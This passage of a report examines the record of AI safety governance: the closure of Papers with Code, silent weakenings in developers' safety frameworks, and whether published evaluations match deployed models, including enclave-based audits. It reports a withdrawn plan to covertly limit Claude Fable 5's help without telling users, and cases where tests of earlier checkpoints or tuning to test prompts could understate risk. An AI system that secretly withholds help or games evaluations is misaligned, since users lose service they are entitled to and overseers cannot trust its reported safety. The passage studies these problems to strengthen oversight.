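The archive is also a better source for the size of the site than the figures in circulation. Codesota gives 79,817 as the number of papers in one place and as the number of links between papers and code in another. It counts 5,628 datasets, where the archive has about 15,000 rows. The two may have counted different things, but anyone can open the archive and count again. (Codesota's 9,327 leaderboards are easier to square with the archive's 2,250 rows, since one row probably covers a whole task with several leaderboards.)

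### How a redirect hides a loss

Old links to Papers with Code can pass an automatic check because the link checker follows the redirect to Hugging Face, whose server returns a success status. Some of the dead links in Supreme Court opinions also seemed to work because sites had redirected them to their home pages.

The redirect can also mislead human readers. Someone who follows a leaderboard link to Hugging Face's list of trending papers sees a normal page on a related subject, and may conclude that the researchers cited the wrong page or that Hugging Face now maintains the results. One Hacker News user wrongly thought Hugging Face had bought Papers with Code "because that's where the domain points to".

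Failures were easier to notice in software that used the site's programming interface. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) reports that the interface stopped responding in July 2025. A program that gets no answer usually stops or logs an error.

Redirects are helpful when each old address leads to its own replacement. If Meta had redirected every leaderboard link to the matching table in an archive, most citations would still work. A checker can test whether a site redirects everything to one place by requesting two old pages and an address that never existed. If all three requests end at the same page, the old pages are probably gone. Recording the final address next to the requested one also catches many of these redirects and takes almost no effort.

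Meta could have avoided the confusion by posting a short notice at the old address with the closing date and a link to the data. The server could have sent the notice with HTTP status code 410, which means that the owner has permanently removed a page. Link checkers would then have reported the loss, and readers would have known where to find the data.

A redirect also depends on whoever owns the destination. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face hosts both the page that the old links now redirect to and the main archive of the data, so one decision by a new owner could affect both.

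López-Moreno and colleagues conclude from the closure that corporate backing does not make a research service permanent, and they want journals to keep their own records of code checks. TIB similarly argues for public institutions, though it was also asking researchers to contribute to its own database. Independence from companies does not guarantee permanence either. López-Moreno and colleagues mention ReScience C, a journal for replications that ran on GitHub and seems to have been inactive since 2019. Keeping copies with several kinds of owner is safer, since a company, a library and a group of volunteers are unlikely to all stop maintaining them at the same time.

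### The 2026 revival

In May 2026 a new Papers with Code appeared at an address ending in ".co" instead of ".com". In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels Rogge (2026) described it as a revival of "the website we all loved". Rogge works on Hugging Face's open-source team and is listed as a member of the archive of the old data. A week after launch, the new site had about 3,000 evaluation results.

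The new site gathers its results differently. Rogge explained on Hacker News that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that for now he verified the results himself. Checking 3,000 results at two minutes each would take one person 100 hours, which is feasible but will get harder as the site grows. Agents can also misread a table, as simpler extraction software sometimes does.

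The old site also had an automated tool for extracting results from papers. But many people contributed to its leaderboards, and any of them could correct a score.

The two sites' coverage also differs. Rogge started with influential papers that he already knew had leading results, so a model's absence from a leaderboard may mean only that the agents have not processed its paper. The new site is broader in accepting blog posts and GitHub projects as well as papers, which suits safety evaluations because developers often publish them outside journals.

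According to TIB, Hugging Face's own leaderboards require a model to be publicly available on Hugging Face, whereas the old Papers with Code accepted any result reported in a paper. The requirement makes scores easier to reproduce, but it excludes models with private weights, including many that safety cases are about.

The new site is easy to mistake for the old one because they share a name. Their programming interfaces also look alike, and both use the same path after the domain name to look up papers. If somebody repairs an old script by changing ".com" to ".co", the script may run without an error and return results from a different database.

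An empty result from the new interface could be misleading. A table of NeurIPS 2025 papers that a user posted on Hugging Face shows that the interface reported success for NeuralPLexer3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, and returned an empty list of code repositories. The developers may have released no code, or the new site may not have found it.

At least one database has already published scores under the ambiguous name. In a data file dated 21 May 2026, Codesota (2026) stated that it had refreshed its results for document-reading models from a "Papers With Code public API dump", without giving the full domain name that would have identified the site. People had contributed many of the old site's scores, none of which was newer than July 2025, whereas AI agents had extracted the new site's scores within the past few weeks or months. Codesota more likely meant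 the new site, because that site had opened a few days earlier and Codesota had reported that the old interface no longer worked.

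## Safety frameworks rewritten without full notice

Developers keep rewriting their safety frameworks, though they rarely remove them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that all twelve provide for updates. It listed Anthropic among the developers with conditions for halting development, citing version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The comparison went out of date in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0. The new version replaced a promise to pause training until Anthropic's security was adequate with a narrower promise to delay while the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

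Anthropic announced that change and explained it at length, but developers don't mention every change. Zhu tried to measure how many they leave out.

### How to count silent changes

Zhu's collection covers the same twelve developers and contains 43 framework files and nine related documents. Only seven have published more than one labelled version, so all the findings about revisions come from those seven. The table shows how they told readers what had changed. A redline is a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked.

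| Developer | Labelled versions | First and latest | Accounts of the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023, July 2026 | Five redlines, two changelogs, one announcement |
| xAI | 5 | February 2025, June 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024, April 2026 | Two announcements, one changelog |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023, April 2025 | One changelog |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025, April 2026 | One changelog |
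| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025, February 2026 | One changelog |
| Naver | 2 | June 2024, July 2026 | One announcement |

Zhu traced 12 of these 19 revisions commitment by commitment. Eight came with a changelog or an announcement, and the other four, all from xAI, had neither.

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which the developer commits itself to doing something, whether it writes "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments that were not in the old one. The resulting list has 710 entries.

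A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what the developer must do as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, while renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because the old wording guaranteed that item, but not if the list begins with "for example".

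Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn that the specific commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining what happened to it. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so readers learn that the schedule changed but not that it became slower.

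A change is "silent" if the account does not mention it at all. The word describes what readers can see, and Zhu draws no conclusions about motives.

The silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For example, Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. Of the 61 commitments across the two versions, it left 56 materially unchanged, weakened four and added one. It marked all five material changes in a published redline, so both rates are 0 ÷ 5, or zero.

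Without the redline, a reader would have had only an entry in Anthropic's online version history and the changelog inside the document. Together these announce three of the five changes. The changelog also mentions that Anthropic had changed how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not in what direction, so that change is partially announced. Neither account mentions the fifth change, which concerns the models that Anthropic uses for comparison when it decides whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model. The rates without the redline are therefore:

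strict rate = (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%

lenient rate = 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

Five changes are too few for a precise estimate. The formula Zhu uses for confidence intervals gives a 95% interval of 12% to 77% for the strict rate.

### What Zhu found

In the eight revisions that came with a changelog or an announcement, developers made 392 material changes. They fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is therefore 64%, and the share not mentioned at all (the lenient rate) is 30%.

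| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% |
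| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the silent changes were important. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's 4,710-word account of the revision.

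OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. A clause on outside evaluation remains, but OpenAI can decide when to use it. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change.

An announcement can also give the wrong impression. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and gave "2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. Version 3.0 removed that figure, the threshold's only number, and referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement nevertheless described the thresholds as "sharpened".

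Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. By the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 rewrite. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

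The gap between 70% and 52% almost disappears under the lenient measure, where the rates are 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it was a weakening. The gap under the strict measure also depends heavily on Google DeepMind, whose two revisions contained 23 weakenings, all silent by that measure, and 17 strengthenings, six of them silent. Without those revisions, Zhu's counts give 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

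### How reliable the rates are

Zhu designed the measure alone and was the only person who coded the entries, relying on language models for much of that work. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one change.

To test the results, Zhu had the same model repeat the work three times and gave a sample of 50 entries to two other Claude models. The models largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the developer had announced a change. On the entries that required a judgement about announcement, the two other models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

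When Zhu rechecked 249 disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes moved from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate counts both categories, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% figure is therefore much less sensitive to these disagreements than the 30% figure.

All the models came from Anthropic, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's revisions. This does not show that the models favoured Anthropic, whose strict rates are near the middle of the table. Zhu has published the texts, the coding rules and every code, so others could repeat the work with another company's models or, better, with people.

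Eight revisions are also too few to show which kind of account works best. Changelogs had a strict rate of 61% and announcements 70%, but when Zhu shuffled the labels at random, a gap at least that large appeared 13% of the time. Zhu also reports that developers who listed more items left less unannounced, with a correlation of −0.58, but with eight revisions this kind of correlation must reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant by the usual test. The reported correlation also shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

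The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. Suppose a developer weakens three promises in one section and announces only one of the changes. If each promise counts separately, two thirds of the changes are silent. If the section counts as a single unit and one announcement is enough, none are. When Zhu recalculated by section under this generous rule, the strict rate fell to 49%. When a section counted as silent if most of its changes were, the rate was 58%. By any of these counts, developers failed to announce about half or more of the material changes.

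It is unclear whether that is unusual, because Zhu did not apply the measure to other kinds of document, such as banks' risk policies or hospitals' safety procedures.

### Replaced and withdrawn files

Zhu's rates cover revisions that developers released under a new version label. They leave out the nine files that developers replaced at the same address or under the same label. Zhu counts two of the nine as material in the main text, but according to the appendix, both material changes are in one file, Meta's version 1.1. One change deleted "match or" from the framework's scope. The other changed the trigger for Meta's promise not to release a model, from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario". Meta uses "threat scenario" for something that could lead to a catastrophic outcome, so this edit may have made the promise stricter.

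Another replacement came in August 2025, two days after xAI published its framework. xAI removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for an AI safety institute, from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. The edit did not change xAI's commitments, but anyone who had cited the first file as evidence of a safety institute's involvement would no longer find that reference in the new one. Google DeepMind handled a small correction better. When it fixed a link in version 2.0, it added a page to the file recording the change.

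Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included detailed plans for security audits, with tests by well-known outside experts. Anthropic left these plans out of version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu counts them as moved rather than removed, because Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes regular tests and independent reviews of the company's security controls. But the only version of the framework Zhu could obtain dates from July 2026. The version that applied in February is one of the three texts that Anthropic withdrew from its compliance portal, so readers cannot check whether the commitment moved immediately or was absent for several months.

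### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

A redline shows every edit, but readers have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, and six of them are editorial, such as the new version number and date. A redline also does not explain the effect of an edit. Anthropic never stated whether the new wording was stronger or weaker for the two changes that its prose accounts did not fully describe.

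Redlines also work best for small revisions. If a developer reorganises a whole document, the software may mark nearly all of it as new. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0 of its policy, which was its largest revision and made 86 material changes. An alternative is to print the two versions side by side, as METR did with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. Readers can then follow a passage that has moved, but they have to spot the differences themselves.

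In its 2026 changelog, Meta wrote that its measure for models at the high risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is clearly a weakening. But a changelog covers only what its writer thought to include. Zhu suggests that many of the omissions may be innocent, because the people who plan a revision think of it as a set of themes and describe those themes without checking every commitment under them.

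Announcements are the best place to find the reasons for changes, but a long announcement can still leave many changes out. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes are silent by the strict measure. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, with a changelog of 358 words, has the lowest rate of silent changes of the eight by the same measure.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. OpenAI's entry for the commitment it dropped might read, "Removed our commitment to enable external research and government access (weaker)." Developers would still decide which changes are material, and a company could hide one serious weakening among 80 trivial entries. Zhu acknowledges that some developers might comply in form only. Publishing a redline with the list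 would let readers look for omissions.

If the old and new files are both public, though, anyone can produce a redline in seconds with ordinary software, and independent monitors already track edits to these policies. Keeping old versions available is therefore the more basic safeguard.

### Why developers revise, and one dispute

Developers often have good reasons to revise their safety frameworks. The general reason, according to METR, is that they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. A framework unchanged since 2023 would be a poor guide to testing the models of 2026.

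Competition is another reason for these revisions. Anthropic said it wanted version 3.0 to contain "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve in the current environment, along with recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and listed this change in its changelog.

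Regulation can also lead a developer to loosen a commitment. Microsoft attributed its new review schedule to "regulatory obligations". California requires a review only once a year, so a company that had promised one every six months could halve the frequency and still comply.

A May 2025 dispute over Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to establish what a developer has disclosed. In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) argued that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4 and may therefore have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

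Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show that a model is approaching the next level. Lovely said the current policy did not include these in detail.

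A reader of the article also argued in Anthropic's favour that it was debatable whether the company had "reached" ASL-3, because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and was applying them as a precaution.

They also disagreed about whether Anthropic had told the public. Lovely wrote that the main version history did not flag the dropped promise, but later updated the article to say that a redline linked on the same page did cover it. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in the redline, which few readers would find and which Lovely had at first overlooked despite looking for the change.

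The redline may also point to an error in Zhu's data. Zhu lists a redline for the May 2025 revision but none for October 2024, which is when Anthropic said it had changed the system. Lovely does not specify which versions the redline compares. If it covers the October 2024 revision, Zhu miscategorized that revision, and its silent rate should be zero under Zhu's rules instead of 56%.

Lovely has the stronger case that Anthropic narrowed its promise, but Anthropic has the stronger case that the launch complied with the policy in force at the time. Both sides could quote the 2023 wording because Anthropic had kept the old policy online.

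### What the laws require

In 2025 these commitments were voluntary. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A developer that weakens a commitment now also reduces what the law requires of it, so notice of such changes is more important.

Under SB 53 (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. It does not have to list the changes or publish a redline, and it may replace the old file with the new one.

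Even when a developer explains why it changed its framework, readers may not know what changed, as with Anthropic's revised weapons threshold in June 2026. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition might cover a company that presented a weakening as an improvement, but it is less clear that it would cover one that didn't mention the weakening.

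New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The Governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 30-day deadline and justification requirement. A developer that fails to publish a required document or comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state office in charge can add publication requirements by regulation, so New York could require a list of changes without passing another law.

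The EU's rules on notice are stricter in some ways, but they give the public less. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. For every update, however small, signatories must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. They must also give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days of approving it.

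Zhu argues that a changelog that describes changes only by theme would satisfy this rule. The AI Office could take a stricter view, since a company that omits a weakened threshold has arguably not described how its framework changed. Either way, the public may never see the changelog, because signatories only have to publish a summary of their framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

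| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | "Material" ones, with no definition | "Material" ones, with no definition | All updates |
| What the developer must explain | Why | Why | How and why |
| Who sees the full text | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office |
| Explicit duty to list every change | No | No | No |
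| Explicit duty to keep old versions public | No | No | No |

All three texts have rules on keeping records, but these cover other material. In California and New York, a developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Signatories to the EU Code must keep certain documentation, including descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It is not clear that either rule would have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing the three earlier versions of its compliance framework.

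It is too early to tell whether these laws have improved disclosure. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67% for the five they completed after that. With so few revisions, the difference may reflect which companies happened to revise in each period.

The state laws may not last either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws. The bill would not affect the EU Code. The AI Office has access to the full text of every update signatories make, so it could compare the versions itself and ask a developer about any change missing from its changelog.

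## Linking a published evaluation to the model in use

If a developer kept every version of its safety framework and system cards online and announced every edit, readers could find out what it had written on any given day, but not whether the model described in a card was the one customers were using. The developer may have tested an earlier version than the one it released, or changed the product after release.

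### The model in OpenAI's o1 card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, noticed that o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the trial version it replaced, on many of OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had weakened the model to make it more usable. Mowshowitz's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* reproduces the reply from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Roon wrote that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. The tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had used an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved before the model was finished) that was worse at following instructions.

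Roon meant to reassure customers that the real o1 was better than the card suggested. But the Preparedness tests are supposed to show whether a model is dangerous, and a weaker model tends to look safer. The card rated o1 as low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and those ratings may have been too low for the model OpenAI released.

On 11 December, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model. Two days later he still had no substantive answer. He concluded that the card, including its results on refusals and jailbreaks, was largely about a different model. This goes further than Roon, who spoke only of some benchmarks.

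Testing an earlier version can be reasonable if the developer says so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that its evaluations used the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. One exception is much of the testing on biological and chemical weapons, which used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Such a version shows what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that it did not compare this version directly with the final model but expects their dangerous capabilities to be "broadly similar", so readers know what it assumed and can question it.

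The same card also shows how easily a developer can attach a result to the wrong model. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that can change its scores. Two weeks later, Anthropic corrected its description of another test because the description included a grading change that was not yet in place for the published runs.

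### Names that lead to new models

Software that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can switch to a different model at any time. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists at least eleven models behind the alias deepseek-chat in less than two years.

| Date of change | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
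| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 Flash |

Some of the changes were large. In March 2025, the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6% to 59.4% while the model name stayed the same. V3.1-Terminus was replaced after a week, so a two-week evaluation that began on 22 September 2025 would have mixed results from two models.

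DeepSeek dated and announced these changes, so anyone who recorded both the alias and the date of a test can work out which model they tested. Aliases also let customers get the newest model without changing their software. But someone who repeats an old test under the same alias after a change will be testing a different model, and DeepSeek reports no safety evaluation of the new model in any of the log's entries for deepseek-chat.

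A version number in a model's name does not necessarily identify a fixed model. DeepSeek announced that it would discontinue deepseek-chat in July 2026 and told customers to use names such as deepseek-v4-flash. On 31 July it began serving a retrained model under that name. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, a model from the next generation.

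### The same weights with different behaviour

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quoted a passage from the original system card in which Anthropic wrote that it would limit, without telling the user, the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models. Possible methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

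Researchers objected strongly. The next day, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would instead go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would be notified. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and launch them sooner, but now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

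Anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at building training systems under the original policy could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best performance, even though the weights were the same ones described in the card. Anthropic has since replaced the passage and noted the change in the card's changelog, so readers now need a copy such as Willison's to see the original wording.

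Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode weakens promises about how a company trains its models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be open about any way it is failing to help, yet software around the model could make it hide this. A company could also apply such a change to only one demographic group or even one person, and outsiders would be very unlikely to notice. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that cover everything between the customer and the model.

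The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, which can affect the answers, while Groq hosts the same model without disclosing which format it uses. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own service.

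### How often outsiders can make the link

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts on four different questions. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

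The nine companies' scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
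| A list of the fixed version behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed version tested | 1 of 9 |
| The fixed version behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to trace a response to the evaluation of that exact model | 0 of 9 |

Most of the companies publish safety results, but almost none identify exactly which model they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match those names to snapshots, so someone who wanted to repeat the test behind GPT-5's coding deception rate of 0.17 would have to guess which snapshot to use.

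Anthropic is the only company whose evaluation names a fixed version. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. Abraham and Bucknall count this as only a partial success because, for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal snapshots. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, but the score may come from a snapshot that customers can't use.

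The zero in the last row reflects a strict standard, and means only that no company proved the link between a response and its evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall define this kind of tracing as matching a response to its evaluation using only public information. Anthropic arguably meets that definition for Opus 4.7, since the name in the response can lead a reader to the right card. Abraham and Bucknall still give it no credit, because the name is only the provider's claim and nothing shows that the weights, instructions and classifiers are the ones the company tested.

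The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models in secret. The paper also has at least one error. According to the text, four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the score printed beside that statement is three of nine.

Outsiders could check whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompts every month. But the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict or may restrict such tests. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The other five prohibit certain competing uses, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

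Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, along with three triggers to replace vague duties to report "material" changes:

- If a model's capabilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, the provider must evaluate it again.
- If its answers to a large set of prompts drift measurably, the provider must update the documentation.
- If the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing, it must log the change within a fixed time.

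The last of these would cover changes that don't alter the weights. Abraham and Bucknall don't specify exact thresholds, and they acknowledge that a provider could keep its model's behavior stable on the test prompts while the behavior drifts on others.

Rules like these would still depend on honest reporting. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, comes closer to proof because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who recorded the hash can later verify that the model is identical. But Replicate supplies the hash, so customers still have to trust that its computers are running the matching files.

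### How an attestable audit works

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to remove most of the need for that trust. They assume that the developer will not share its weights with the auditor, and that the auditor will not share its test questions with the developer, who could use them to cheat.

Their design relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware contains a secret key that nobody can extract. It uses this key to sign a measurement, a kind of hash, of the software running in the enclave. An audit then proceeds as follows:

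1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect and rebuild. It creates a new encryption key and publishes the public half in a signed attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature, and compare the measurement with that of the public image. If both are right, only the expected software can decrypt what they send.
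4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the rest of the process, and produces a single overall result.
6. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to a hash of the model and a hash of the test. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log and shuts down.

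Customers then use the model through another enclave, which computes the hash of the weights and stops if the hash does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This would complete the chain of custody that Abraham and Bucknall could not find at any company.

Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature covers the result, but their pseudocode for the audit signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. If a programmer copied the pseudocode exactly, somebody could replace the result without invalidating the signature.

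The design also includes an optional step for models too large for the audit enclave. The developer can have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The signature doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The auditor tests the small version, but customers may use the large one. The o1 card had the same problem, although here the log would at least disclose it.

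### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

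| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these rates, a million-token test would take more than six days in the enclave and cost $58. The GPU would finish it in under 90 minutes for about $1.20.

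The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

The toxicity rates amount to 12 replies out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU, so the test was too small to show whether compression made the model more or less toxic. The gap on MMLU is probably real. It comes from differences in precision and settings, so anyone who took the audited score as the full model's score would be misled.

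Most of the overhead came from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce it to about five times, and noted that the technology did not yet support several GPUs at once. A later survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), puts the overhead of Nvidia's protected mode at under 7% for a Llama model of this size and near zero for a much larger one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the connections between GPUs, so that a protected model can run across several. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong argument against audits of this kind.

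A purely mathematical proof would avoid the need to trust the hardware, but it still has a large overhead. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

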